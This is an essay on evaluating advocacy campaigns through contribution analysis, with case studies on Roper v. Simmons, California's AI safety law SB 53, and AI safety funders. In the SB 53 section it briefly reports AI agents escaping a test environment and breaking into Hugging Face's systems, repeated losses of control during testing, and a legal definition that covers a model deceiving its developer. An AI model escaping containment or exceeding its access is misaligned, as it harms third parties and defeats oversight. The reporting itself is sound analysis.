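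The best evidence for the final push is in the first row of the table. Wyoming and South Dakota raised the number of death-penalty states that exempted juveniles from 16 to 18, the same number that had exempted people with intellectual disabilities when the Court decided *Atkins*. The South Dakota house passed its bill by only two votes, and the National Coalition's spokesman said that students the coalition had trained won over two legislators. He was not a neutral witness, but his claim is specific enough to check with the two legislators.

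Two facts weaken the argument. Governors signed both bills on 3 March 2004, less than two months after the Court took the case, which means much of the lobbying must have drawn on earlier work and money. And Justice O'Connor, who pointed out at the hearing that the numbers matched, then voted the other way.

The similarity between the briefs and the opinion is weaker evidence of the briefs' influence than it seems. Conner and Williams stress that Kennedy drew on the three points the briefs had made. But Simmons's lawyer also argued from the trend in the states and from world opinion, and the Missouri court had already applied the logic of *Atkins* to juveniles. An opinion in Simmons's favor would probably have used these arguments without the briefs. The Court's use of the science is better evidence that advocacy mattered. Victor Streib, a law professor who had campaigned on the issue since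 the 1980s, thought the brain research would have no bearing on the constitutional question, yet the Court relied on the differences between adolescents and adults. Somebody made that case well, though the research came largely from scientists whom the MacArthur Foundation had already funded for years.

Patton's rejection of the other rival explanation, that earlier or outside influences mattered more, is puzzling. A contribution claim doesn't require it, because the final push could have been a necessary part of the causal package even if thirty years of groundwork mattered more. Rejecting this explanation also means ranking the influences, and his own account gives reason not to. He describes decades of organising without which there would have been nothing to push, and argues that nobody can separate the effects of the campaign's parts.

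The public evidence makes it likely that the final push contributed something. It probably helped with two of the state bans and gave the Court a well-organised set of briefs. The evidence available so far can't show whether the vote would have gone the other way without it. "Contributed significantly" sounds more confident than Patton's own acknowledgement that the Court's deliberations are private and that until the justices or their clerks talk, "we are left to speculate."

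The difference matters to a funder. The ruling spared about 70 people a death sentence. If the final push raised the chance of winning by ten percentage points, it prevented an expected seven death sentences, at a cost of about $286,000 each. If it raised the chance by only one point, the cost was about $2.9 million each, which is also compatible with Patton's conclusion.

Atlantic had also chosen the campaign partly because its staff thought that the advocates were close to a big win, that it would take relatively little money, and that they would know the result soon, according to the foundation's own history of this work, *Advocacy for Impact* (Brown, 2018). These are sensible reasons to make a grant, but they also give reason to expect a success that owed little to it, much as a public lender may add little by joining a loan that a private bank has already arranged. However, some of the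 advocates thought the case had come too early, and Streib says that most of them expected to lose.

After the ruling, Atlantic decided to work for complete abolition of the death penalty, when five other funders together were spending about $3 million a year. It made that plan in 2005, the year it commissioned Patton's twelve-month study, so it probably didn't wait for his findings. Atlantic eventually spent about $60 million. In *Creating Momentum*, Patton and Sherwood concluded that the money was "a contributing factor" in growing momentum towards abolition. A claim about momentum is convenient because no vote can disprove it. Executions and death sentences began to fall in the 1990s, well before Atlantic's first grant.

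### Writing down the rivals first

Patton had to reconstruct the campaign after the decision, when people had moved on to other things. In *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work*, Kane, Levine and colleagues try to make the search for rival explanations more orderly. They applied Mayne's steps to two American policy cases to find out whether and how an advocacy effort had made a difference. In their version, evaluators identify rival explanations in the second step, alongside the theory of change, before they gather any evidence. For *Roper*, evaluators would have written down "Kennedy would have been persuaded by *Atkins* and the existing trend" and asked both sides' lawyers about it directly.

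They also add a seventh step to Mayne's six, in which the advocates use the finding to review and improve their work. In their cases, the evaluators aimed to produce a short, evidence-based story that a coalition could use to choose its next strategy. A coalition planning another campaign would gain less from hearing that it "contributed" than from learning that its state lobbying changed votes while its advertisements reached nobody, or that a change of committee chair caused most of what it had credited to its own meetings.

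### Starting from what changed

All these evaluations began with a policy that somebody already cared about. *Outcome harvesting*, which the evaluator Ricardo Wilson-Grau developed with several colleagues, begins by collecting changes of every size and then works backward to identify who contributed to them. The method suits campaigns whose plans have changed so often that the original targets are no longer very relevant.

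In this method, an outcome is a change in what a person, group or institution does. The evaluator asks the advocates which changes they have seen and turns each into a short statement of what changed, why it matters and how the advocates contributed. The statement must be specific enough to check, which "awareness increased" is not. For the campaign against lead paint, it might read: "In March the health minister ordered paint tests in all state nurseries. In January the parents' group had sent her results from eleven nurseries, nine of which had failed."

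The evaluator then goes through the drafts with the advocates and makes the vague ones more specific. In the next step, *substantiation*, the evaluator shows some or all of the statements to people who know about the change but are not part of the campaign, such as a ministry official or a journalist who covered the story. They say whether they agree with each statement and add comments. Finally, the evaluator looks for patterns across the confirmed outcomes, and the advocates discuss what to do about them.

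Harvesting can turn up results that no plan mentioned, and its small, dated statements are much easier to refute than a general claim of influence. Its main weakness is that advocates propose the outcomes, so the collection will contain few failures and few changes for the worse. Someone has to ask about negative outcomes, such as a minister who stopped taking the group's calls.

Outside informants can confirm only what they know. The ministry official may know that the minister ordered the tests but not why. An evaluator should therefore ask separately about what changed and what contributed to it, and only then share the parents' account. Counting outcomes is also of little use, because an order to test every nursery and a sympathetic remark in a speech each count as one.

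### The Dutch evaluation of international advocacy

The Dutch government attempted something similar on a larger scale with MFS II, a scheme that funded alliances of Dutch development organisations from 2011 to 2015. One part of its evaluation covered international lobbying and advocacy by eight of the alliances. The evaluators checked whether an issue had reached the agenda, a policy had changed, or governments and companies had changed their practices. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Advocacy for Development* (2016), which introduces a book of lessons from the work, this was the largest evaluation of advocacy for development in history.

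Sorting results this way keeps evaluators from counting a speech as a reform. It also suits campaigns on international problems, where an alliance may spend five years getting a subject onto a body's agenda and wait another ten for a vote. But not every campaign produces all three kinds of result, or produces them in order. A company can change its practice to prevent a law from being passed, and a government can adopt a policy that it never carries out.

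Researchers who worked on the evaluation came to doubt the value of relying on theories of change. They found that advocacy developed through the advocates' dealings with other people, and that results emerged that nobody could have predicted from the plan. They proposed studying the advocates' "practices of change" as well. The European Evaluation Society took up the idea in a 2022 blog post, adding that advocates can measure their own growing capacity to influence a policy even when the policy is beyond their control.

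Both suggestions are reasonable, but they make it easier to avoid unfavourable findings. If an evaluator writes the theory of change after the results are in, it will fit them. The alliances could avoid this by dating each version of the theory and keeping the old ones, so that readers can see what they expected before each change of plan. Capacity is worth measuring, but excellent staff and contacts do not show a capacity for advocacy if the organisation never influences anything.

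### Claims for the whole coalition

Youth Today noted at the time that no single organisation could claim credit for the ruling in *Roper*. An evaluator can avoid disputes over who did most by making the claim for the coalition as a whole and then describing what each member did. The MacArthur Foundation's *National Campaign to Reform State Juvenile Justice Systems* (2016) words its claim this way, describing the foundation as "part of a group of funders" behind a campaign that helped to advance reforms in thirty states.

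A joint claim is often the most accurate one available. If the bar association's lawyers needed the state bans to cite, and the state organisers needed the lawyers to cite them, then their separate effects overlap, as with the training and the loans in the town with 100 jobs. A joint claim is also better for the coalition, because members who expect an evaluator to rank them have a reason to hoard contacts and talk to the press first.

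A claim about a coalition's contribution depends on who is counted as a member. The groups that met the funders in early 2004 were a small coalition with a budget, and a claim about them is useful to a funder but hard to prove. If the coalition includes everyone who worked against the juvenile death penalty after 1980, it certainly contributed to the ruling, but no one can fund that group again. Evaluators should define the coalition before looking at the evidence, because otherwise they tend to widen it until the claim is easy to defend.

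A foundation deciding whether to renew one member's grant could usefully ask what the others would have done if that member had dropped out. This would help more than a joint claim or an estimate of the member's share. In the campaign, for example, the Juvenile Law Center in Philadelphia helped to write a brief for youth organisations, and the American Civil Liberties Union declined to sign because the argument that teenagers reason poorly could undermine its work for their rights. Fifty-two other organisations signed, so its absence probably made little difference. Losing the centre that recruited the signatories and coordinated the briefs would surely have mattered more, unless another group had the staff and contacts to take over. Members can usually say who could have replaced whom, and they may answer more frankly about roles than about credit.

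### Learning from campaigns that lost

Most campaigns fail, according to Teles and Schmitt, yet funders have more reason to commission studies of victories. An evaluator who studies only winning campaigns will find that they had strong coalitions and disciplined messages, but won't notice that many losing campaigns had them too. The failed campaign for limits on carbon emissions, for example, would have done well on most lists of such strengths.

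A close defeat can be as informative as a close win. South Dakota passed its ban by two votes. Around the same time, advocates in New Hampshire got a bill through both houses of their legislature, but the governor vetoed it. The New Hampshire campaign may still have done at least as well at persuading legislators. Comparing the two would show an evaluator that New Hampshire's theory of change failed at the last step, and whether the advocates could have influenced the governor.

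Advocates sometimes learn from a loss what the obstacle is. When Streib toured state legislatures in the 1980s with evidence about adolescents, several legislators told him they agreed but could not risk looking soft on the death penalty. Later campaigners sent doctors to talk about the brain and kept the argument focused on children. In 2002 the Supreme Court declined to hear a juvenile death penalty case, but four justices published their dissent, so the campaigners knew they needed one more vote.

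Failed campaigns can also have effects. The Equal Rights Amendment, which would have written equality of the sexes into the US Constitution, never took effect, but Teles and Schmitt credit the campaign for it with changes made through the courts that achieved much of what it wanted. Claims like this need care because any losing campaign can say it laid the groundwork for later change. Soon after the defeat, an evaluator can ask the advocates what the groundwork consists of, such as six new sponsors or a trained network in ten states, and then check two years later whether it still exists and whether anybody has used it.

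Funders could prepare for either a win or a loss by choosing which campaigns to evaluate before they know the results. They could also ask a few well-informed outsiders, at the start and again before the vote, how likely the policy is to pass with the campaign and without it. These forecasts are only opinions for a single campaign, but over thirty campaigns a funder could at least see whether its grantees won more often than the outsiders had expected, and whether it had been funding campaigns that were already close to winning.

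## A worked example from California's 2025 AI safety law

On 29 September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed Senate Bill 53, the first American state law written specifically for the safety of the most powerful AI systems. Advocacy groups campaigned for it, experts advised on it and companies lobbied over it, so it raises the same questions as *Roper*. This illustration uses only public documents. A full evaluation would also need interviews and private papers, which could overturn some of the judgements below.

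### What the law requires

The law applies to anyone who trains an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which only a few companies can afford. Those with annual revenues above $500 million have the strictest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and comply with it. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of its risk assessment. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally.

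Smaller developers above the computing threshold have lighter duties. All developers above the threshold must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and none may punish safety staff for reporting a serious danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill a "very light-touch approach" because each company sets its own safety standards (*SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025, an analysis for the bill's last committee hearing).

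### From the veto to the signature

- *September 2024.* Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same author, state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required safety testing and outside audits, with heavy penalties if a model caused harm. Newsom then asked a working group of experts to recommend something more workable.
- *January to May 2025.* Wiener introduced SB 53, and the state Senate passed it. It did not yet require any company to publish anything about safety.
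- *June 2025.* The working group published its final report, which recommended transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation.
- *Summer 2025.* The US Senate rejected, by 99 votes to 1, a proposal to stop states from regulating AI.
- *July 2025.* Wiener added the duties to publish safety protocols and report incidents. An Assembly committee added audits, starting in 2030.
- *5 September 2025.* After talks with the governor's office and others, Wiener narrowed the bill. Anthropic, one of the companies it would regulate, supported it.
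- *12–13 September 2025.* The bill passed its final votes by 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

Comparing versions of a bill is a cheap form of process tracing, because each change has a date.

| Provision | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53, April 2025 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Employees | Employees | Employees and contractors | Employees who handle safety risks |
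| Plan for a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Published safety protocols | Yes, with redactions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audits | Yes | No | From 2030 | No |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat offences | No fine set | $10 million | $1 million |
| Who could change the law's scope | A new state board | No one but the legislature | The attorney general | The legislature, with official advice |

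The July column includes the committee's changes from that month. The whistleblower protection and the computing cluster came straight from SB 1047, so an evaluator could hardly credit them to a campaign that began in 2025. The duty to publish safety protocols is a better subject, because it was dropped from the text after the veto and somebody had to restore it.

### A claim that could turn out to be false

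In California, a bill's "sponsor" is usually an outside group that proposes it or helps the author to write and promote it. SB 53 had three: Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, the Secure AI Project, and Economic Security California Action. A contribution claim for them might read:

*The three sponsors helped to bring about California's duty on large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They helped Wiener to write the July 2025 text, and in September they persuaded the governor's office to keep the duty while other parts of the bill went.*

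This claim covers only the coalition of groups that the legislature named as sponsors, but it may still be too broad. At the September hearing, the witness for Economic Security California Action spoke only about the computing cluster. If her group left the safety framework to the other two, the claim should name only those two.

Each of the four links in the theory of change needs its own hoop test, which a true claim should pass, and its own smoking-gun test, which a false claim would rarely pass.

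| Link | Hoop test | Smoking-gun test |
|---|---|---|
| The sponsors' help leads Wiener to add the duty in July | They were already working with him before July | A dated draft from a sponsor contains wording that later appears in the bill |
| Their campaign wins legislators' votes | They approached members before the votes | A doubtful member says a sponsor changed their mind, and staff notes from the time agree |
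| They keep the duty in the bill in September | They took part in the talks or commented on drafts | The governor's office proposes to drop the duty, then gives way and cites a sponsor's argument |
| The amended bill leads Newsom to sign | The changes answer objections from his veto message | A memo advises him to sign because of a change that a sponsor negotiated |

There are at least four rival explanations. Wiener might have carried much the same bill without the sponsors. The working group's report might have determined the bill's contents. The companies might have accepted it to avoid something stricter. European rules might already have set the standard, leaving California with little to decide.

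### Evidence for the sponsors

The first link passes its hoop test. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) named all three sponsors in April, three months before the duty to publish protocols appeared in the bill. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a later floor analysis, lists them as the bill's "source". The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reported that Encode "helped draft SB 53", but not which parts. The sponsors were therefore in a position to supply the text, but establishing whether they did would require the drafts.

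Winning over legislators was probably the least important link. The legislature had already passed SB 1047, a much tougher bill, in 2024, so the obstacle that year was the governor. The sponsors assembled a broad coalition, but counting the entries on the committee's list of registered supporters overstates its size, because three of the more than fifty entries are versions of Encode's own name.

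The September talks matter most, but there is little public evidence about them. CalMatters' transcript of the 11 September hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), records Adam Billen of Encode telling the committee that the final amendments resulted from negotiations "both with the Governor's admin and stakeholders". Wiener gave a similar account, but neither said who had asked for which changes.

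From the documents alone, an evaluator could more easily show that the bill's opponents contributed to the final text than that its sponsors did. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed about a dozen changes and wrote that their purpose was "to address opposition concerns". The amendments removed the audits and cut the maximum penalty by 90 per cent. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies thanked Wiener for the improvements, though they still opposed the bill unless he amended it further.

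The bill was getting weaker in most respects, but it may have become stricter in one. In the committee's July summary, a large developer had to "write, implement" and publish its protocol. In the September summary, the developer also had to "comply with" the protocol. The extra words could have come from a sponsor, from Wiener's staff or from the committee, which had promised in July to add detail to the enforcement provisions. An evaluator should ask about them in the first interview, because they make the framework more than a publicity exercise.

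Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, has also said that OpenAI wrote to Newsom to try to "gut" the bill by exempting companies that work with the federal government on testing. OpenAI's chief strategy officer replied that it had not opposed SB 53 and had only sent comments on harmonising it with other standards. The signed law has no such automatic exemption, but it lets the Office of Emergency Services accept federal rules as a substitute if they are at least as strict. This provision looks like a compromise, and the people who negotiated it would know whether a sponsor had a part in it.

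California's lobbying filings could help with some of the hoop tests, because they record which organisations lobbied on a bill. They don't record what anyone said, so they cannot supply smoking-gun evidence.

### Would Wiener have done it anyway?

Wiener probably would have carried some bill. He said on the law podcast *Scaling Laws* that start-up founders and people at AI companies had first asked him to talk about safety, and that SB 1047 grew out of a series of dinners with them (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). After SB 1047 was vetoed, he put its two least controversial parts into a new bill and planned to consider adding more once the working group had reported.

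He did not mention the sponsors in the interview, but this is only weak evidence that they were unimportant. Politicians often leave out the groups that helped them, and the interviewers didn't ask. Suppose there was a 70 per cent chance that he would leave the sponsors out if they had been important, and an 85 per cent chance if they hadn't. Someone who began 50 per cent confident that they were important should drop only to about 45 per cent.

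Wiener's commitment is a strong rival explanation if the claim is that there would have been no bill without the sponsors, but a much weaker one if the claim is that they helped write this bill, because a senator who is determined to pass something still needs people to draft clauses and answer objections. When the intervention began also matters. If any of the sponsors had worked with him on SB 1047, his determination in 2025 could partly be a result of that earlier work.

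### Did the experts decide the content?

Nearly everyone involved said publicly that the report shaped the bill. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the California Governor's Office said that the law built on the report's recommendations, and quoted Wiener and the working group's three leaders but none of the sponsors. In *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025), the Los Angeles Times called the group's proposals the basis for SB 53. The disclosure duties also entered the bill within weeks of the final report, which is consistent with these accounts.

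These statements are less independent than they look. Newsom had commissioned the report, so crediting it justified his veto. The sponsors needed his signature, so they had good reason to present their bill as his experts' idea. In a release on 9 July, Encode AI (2025) said that the amendments would "codify recommendations" from the working group. Encode might well have said the same if it had written every word of them itself. So neither its release nor the governor's praise is good evidence that the experts did everything and Encode did little.

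The text of SB 53 is more useful evidence because it can be compared with other bills. SB 1047 included a duty to publish safety protocols before the working group existed. New York's legislature had also passed a bill, the RAISE Act, that required safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection, without a report from Newsom's experts. The Assembly committee noted that SB 53 went further than New York's bill by requiring a transparency report for each released model, which the working group had recommended. The working group's report therefore probably accounts for that requirement, but the idea of publishing a safety framework predated the group.

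The bill departed from the report in two places, so the report alone did not determine its content. The experts warned against using company size to decide whom to regulate, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis of SB 53 (2025) proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare small start-ups, and the September amendments raised it to $500 million. The experts also stressed independent evaluation, but the September amendments removed the audits.

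The report most likely made disclosure rules acceptable to a governor who had vetoed stricter ones. That is an important contribution, but it does not rule out one by the sponsors. Somebody still had to turn the experts' recommendations into clauses, so both contributions could belong to the same causal package.

### Company acceptance and European rules

The companies had reasons to prefer SB 53 to the alternatives. SB 1047 showed what a stricter law could look like. New York's bill, then awaiting its governor's decision, had penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations. Waiting for Congress to override state rules was also less attractive after the federal ban on them had failed.

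Anthropic's letter of support is consistent with this. It contrasted disclosure with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before, and said that SB 53 would formalise what Anthropic and many of its competitors already did. It also gave a different motive, which was that without a law, competition could tempt companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. Other large developers said less. At the hearing, the committee's vice-chair asked why the big platforms had taken no position, and Wiener replied that he couldn't speak for them. After the bill was signed, *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* (Jacobs, 2025) reported mild approval from OpenAI and Meta, both of which had opposed SB 1047.

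This explanation may explain why Newsom faced less resistance in 2025, but it doesn't explain where the bill came from. Companies can only settle for a mild law if somebody is threatening a harsher one, and advocates were among those doing so. If the sponsors' campaigning made the threat credible, company acceptance would be a step in their theory of change rather than a rival explanation. To tell which it was, an evaluator would need to know whom the companies were worried about, and the evidence for that would be in their internal emails.

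Of the four rival explanations, European influence explains the law's text least well. The Assembly committee named the EU's AI Act as one of three inspirations, along with SB 1047 and the working group's report. But the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, while SB 53 has the same threshold as SB 1047, 10²⁶. European rules might have reduced companies' objections, since a company that has to write such documents for the EU can publish them in California at little extra cost, but they don't explain why California passed its own law.

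### What the evidence supports

The public documents support the modest claim that the three groups sponsored the bill from early 2025, recruited support, testified for it and probably contributed to its passage. They also make it very likely that the working group's report contributed to the disclosure rules and that industry opposition contributed to the cuts.

The specific claim about the safety framework remains unproven. It has passed one hoop test, on timing, and nobody has yet produced a smoking gun. Three questions need interviews:

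- Who wrote the framework duty, and who added the words "comply with"?
- Did the governor's office ever want to remove the duty, and who talked it out of doing so?
- What would Wiener have put in the bill if the sponsors had worked on something else?

The best witnesses would be Newsom's legislative staff and the Chamber of Commerce's lobbyists, who have no reason to flatter the sponsors.

OpenAI may have seen some of the relevant documents. In 2025 it served Calvin with a subpoena that, he says, demanded his communications with lawmakers about SB 53. The subpoena is at most straw-in-the-wind evidence that OpenAI thought Encode had been influential. OpenAI said it was looking for links to Elon Musk, with whom it was in litigation, and it sent a nearly identical demand to the Midas Project, a watchdog group that did not sponsor the bill. The messages themselves would be far better evidence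 of whether Encode had influence.

Even all of those messages would not show what percentage of the credit each party deserves. The law needed both Wiener's bill and Newsom's signature, and it may have needed the sponsors and the experts too. Their effects overlap, like those of the training and the loans in the town with 100 jobs, so evaluators could divide the credit only by using an agreed rule.

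A funder could still ask well-informed people for a counterfactual estimate. If they put the chance of the framework duty becoming law at 95 per cent with the sponsors and between 60 and 90 per cent without them, the sponsors would have added 5 to 35 percentage points.

### After the law took effect

The analysis so far covers only the passage of SB 53. The claim that the law has made anyone safer depends on further steps: companies publish frameworks, the frameworks change what the companies do, and those changes prevent harm. The sponsors could have been essential to passing the law without reducing any risk, for instance if companies only wrote down what they were already doing.

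The law took effect on 1 January 2026. In February, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that Wiener thought it too soon to judge. At about the same time, *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (Mondaq) noted that the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official system for incident reports, though companies could use an interim contact. The state's first anonymised summary of incidents is not due until January 2027.

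The first public dispute about compliance concerns the duty in the sponsors' claim. OpenAI published a framework in May 2026 under which it would give each new model a risk level in four categories, including loss of control. In September, the Midas Project accused it of releasing three models without publishing those levels. OpenAI answered that it complies with the law and had assessed the models under a different internal framework, according to *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (Capital, 2026), a Romanian article that draws on reporting by Fortune. The Midas Project supported SB 53 and is hardly neutral about OpenAI, but anyone can compare the framework with what the company published. Without a law that requires companies to follow their own frameworks, outsiders could not have made this complaint with a possible $1 million penalty behind it. The complaint is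 therefore some evidence that the law has made companies easier to hold to account, though not yet that OpenAI did anything differently.

The state's largest enforcement action so far seems to rest on older laws. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), he brought two claims, one for public nuisance and one under the state's Unfair Competition Law, and asked for $2,500 per violation. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle form part of the case, but neither that article nor the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes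 After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions such a breach. No court has ruled on the suit, which OpenAI says singles it out over a problem every major AI company has identified.

The break-in shows that the law was not sufficient to prevent a serious incident, though nobody had claimed it was. We can't tell from the break-in whether there would have been more such incidents without the law. International Business Times UK reports that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but there is no comparable figure for a year without SB 53.

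It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in under SB 53. In the July 2025 version of the bill, a critical safety incident included a loss of control that damaged property. The September amendments limited this to a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face attack would now count only under another part of the definition, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The narrower definition was one of the changes made to address opponents' concerns, and it may have helped get the bill signed. If the interviews show that the sponsors helped negotiate the September text, an evaluator should record the narrower definition as part of the sponsors' contribution too.

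## What contribution claims can show about AI safety research and grants

The sponsors of SB 53 can point to a law as their result. Most AI safety money pays for research and for training people to do it, in the hope of making a catastrophe less likely. Nobody can observe whether the likelihood has fallen, so funders and training programmes judge themselves by results they can observe, such as careers and publications.

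### How funders and training programmes judge their impact

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, it gave $400 million in 2025, while the next largest funder gave $60 million. It supports three organisations that help people into AI safety careers. MATS pairs research fellows with mentors, BlueDot Impact runs free courses, and 80,000 Hours gives career advice and suggests candidates to employers.

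None of the four appears to have published a contribution analysis of its work. They rely mainly on surveys and counts. 80,000 Hours (2025) reviewed its programmes since 2023, and MATS (2026) used an alumni survey in an unsigned analysis of how it selects fellows. BlueDot Impact's best figures are older and come from a 2024 survey reported in *2022 AI alignment course impact*. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker describes the funder's own survey in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*.

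| Organisation | What it did | Result | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Asked 329 people in or near the field in 2023 for the top four influences on their careers | 60% named a programme it funded | Causal |
| MATS, 2024 | Asked alumni whether their publications would have happened without it | 78% answered "possibly" or "probably" not | Counterfactual |
| MATS, 2025 | Asked 123 alumni how it had helped them | 32 named skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 connections | Causal |
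| BlueDot Impact, 2024 | Compared graduates' survey answers with their career plans from 2022 | 20 would not otherwise be working on AI safety | Counterfactual |
| 80,000 Hours, job board | Counted people who found a position through it | 142 in 2024 | Causal |
| 80,000 Hours, candidate searches | Checked whether the employer already knew of the person it hired | 15 hires in the first part of 2025 | Counterfactual |

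The 60 per cent in the first row is the proportion of people who named a funded programme as an influence. Each of them could also name three other influences, so this figure is not a share of the credit, and neither are the others.

The BlueDot evaluation shows how much the result depends on whether one counts everyone who went on to work in AI safety or only those who did so because of the course. Two years after the 2022 course, 123 participants, or 37 per cent of the cohort, were working roughly full-time on AI safety. But 18 of them had already been doing so when the course began, and BlueDot Impact estimated that only 20 of the other 105, about 6 per cent of the cohort, would not have got there without it.

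It also says that it accelerated the other 85. If it saved each of them six months, that would add up to more than 42 years of work, so the acceleration could matter a great deal, but its value depends on how many months the course saved. BlueDot Impact says on its current website that 25 per cent of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. It doesn't define an impactful role there or estimate how many graduates would have found one anyway, so we can't use the figure to answer any of the three questions.

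The MATS figure of 78 per cent is also hard to interpret, because "possibly" could mean a one in ten chance. MATS reports that only 46 per cent of the alumni responded. If all 72 respondents answered this question, about 56 of them gave one of those two answers. There were about 157 alumni, so the proportion among all alumni could be from 36 per cent, if none of the others would have given one of them, to 90 per cent, if all of the others would have.

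In its 2026 analysis, MATS sensibly treats its newer survey as evidence of the most the programme might have achieved, because successful alumni are more likely to respond. It also concludes that connections and credentials "dominate" the answers. That holds only if we add connections, CVs and mentors' references together, because skill was the most common single answer. The ranking depends on how we group the answers, as it did for the lenders in the town with 100 jobs.

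Coefficient Giving surveyed people who were already working in the field or looked likely to. Their answers show what people who entered the field believe led them there. But the funder can't tell from these answers how many others joined the same university groups and went into other work, such as banking, or whether those who entered the field were interested enough in AI to have found another way in.

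The 80,000 Hours searches come closest to testing a counterfactual with evidence other than the participant's own opinion. In the 15 cases, the employer wasn't otherwise considering the person, and the person hadn't applied by another route. This is good evidence that the person would not have got that job without the search. 80,000 Hours also says the role would probably have stayed unfilled, but the employer might have hired its second choice. To find out, someone would have to ask the employer who else was on the list.

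MATS could run a stronger test with records it already holds. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme, mentors ranked the applicants, and about 120 received offers. MATS could use the cut-off method to compare where the last people to receive offers and the first people on the waiting lists are working two years later. It would need to combine several years of applicants to get enough people, and the comparison could miss most of the programme's value if that value comes from a few exceptional fellows.

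### How safety frameworks spread

Evaluators can trace at least one AI safety idea from a research group's proposal into company practice and then into law. In September 2023 ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was later renamed METR, proposed that developers write "responsible scaling policies". ARC Evals' *Responsible Scaling Policies* defines these as policies that specify how capable a model the developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue. For example, a company might promise to improve its security before training any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

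Anthropic published the first such policy in the same month. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also published detailed policies by May 2024, when sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to evaluate their models for severe risks and reduce those risks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). In the 2025 edition, METR reports that four more companies had joined and that twelve had published policies. California's SB 53 later required the largest developers to publish a framework.

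A contribution claim for METR might read: *by defining safety frameworks with capability thresholds and discussing them with developers, METR helped to bring about the frameworks that twelve companies had published by March 2025.*

The timing is a problem for the first link. METR's news page dates the proposal to 26 September, and a company could hardly have read it and then written and approved a policy within days, so the public proposal is unlikely to explain Anthropic's policy. But ARC Evals wrote in the proposal that it had been "consulting with several parties" on the idea, so it could have influenced Anthropic privately. The two organisations also used the same unusual name for the document, which would be a strange coincidence if they had never discussed it. Their drafts and emails might show who suggested it to whom.

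There are at least three rival explanations. Anthropic's own staff might have come up with the idea, and the other companies might have copied it. Companies might have wanted to show that they didn't need stricter regulation. Or the governments at Seoul might have caused most of the spread.

The case for Seoul is fairly strong. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes all twelve companies as publishing after the summit. In METR's chronology, three of them already had detailed policies, but nine in the ten months after the summit is still a faster rate than three in the eight months before it. Signing was not enough by itself, though, since METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories, including Mistral AI, that had published no framework by December 2025.

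The Seoul summit could also be a step in METR's theory of change. If METR influenced the first three policies, and the officials who drafted the commitments took the idea from those policies, then the summit helped spread METR's idea. If the officials arrived at the idea independently, the summit is a rival explanation for the later frameworks. An evaluator could ask the officials what they had read before writing the first draft.

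An evaluation could also check how many of the twelve frameworks resemble the original proposal. METR notes in its comparison that the policies differ substantially. NVIDIA and Cohere, for instance, emphasise risks in particular areas of use rather than only catastrophic ones. If some frameworks have no threshold that would make the company act differently, METR's claim should cover fewer than twelve.

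Most of the public evidence comes from METR, which keeps the list of policies, compares them and offers to help companies write their own. Few others could have compiled the evidence so well, but METR has an interest in the answer. A glossary entry in *Responsible Scaling Policies* (elifland, 2023) credits ARC Evals with the proposal and Anthropic with implementing a version of it. This is weak confirmation, because elifland may have relied on what ARC Evals had said.

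METR probably contributed to the early frameworks, but it is much less clear that companies would have published nothing similar without it, since several governments and at least one company also wanted something like them.

### A promise that lasted less than three years

An outcome can also weaken after an evaluator has recorded it. In 2023 some supporters valued these policies mainly for their promise to stop. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an essay from that year, defended them by arguing that a company could build larger models only if its safety tests allowed it.

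Anthropic replaced its policy with a new version in February 2026. It dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). An evaluator who counts pledges to pause would have recorded a gain in 2023 and a loss in 2026, but one who counts published frameworks would see no change in 2026, because Anthropic still has a framework and has updated it several times since.

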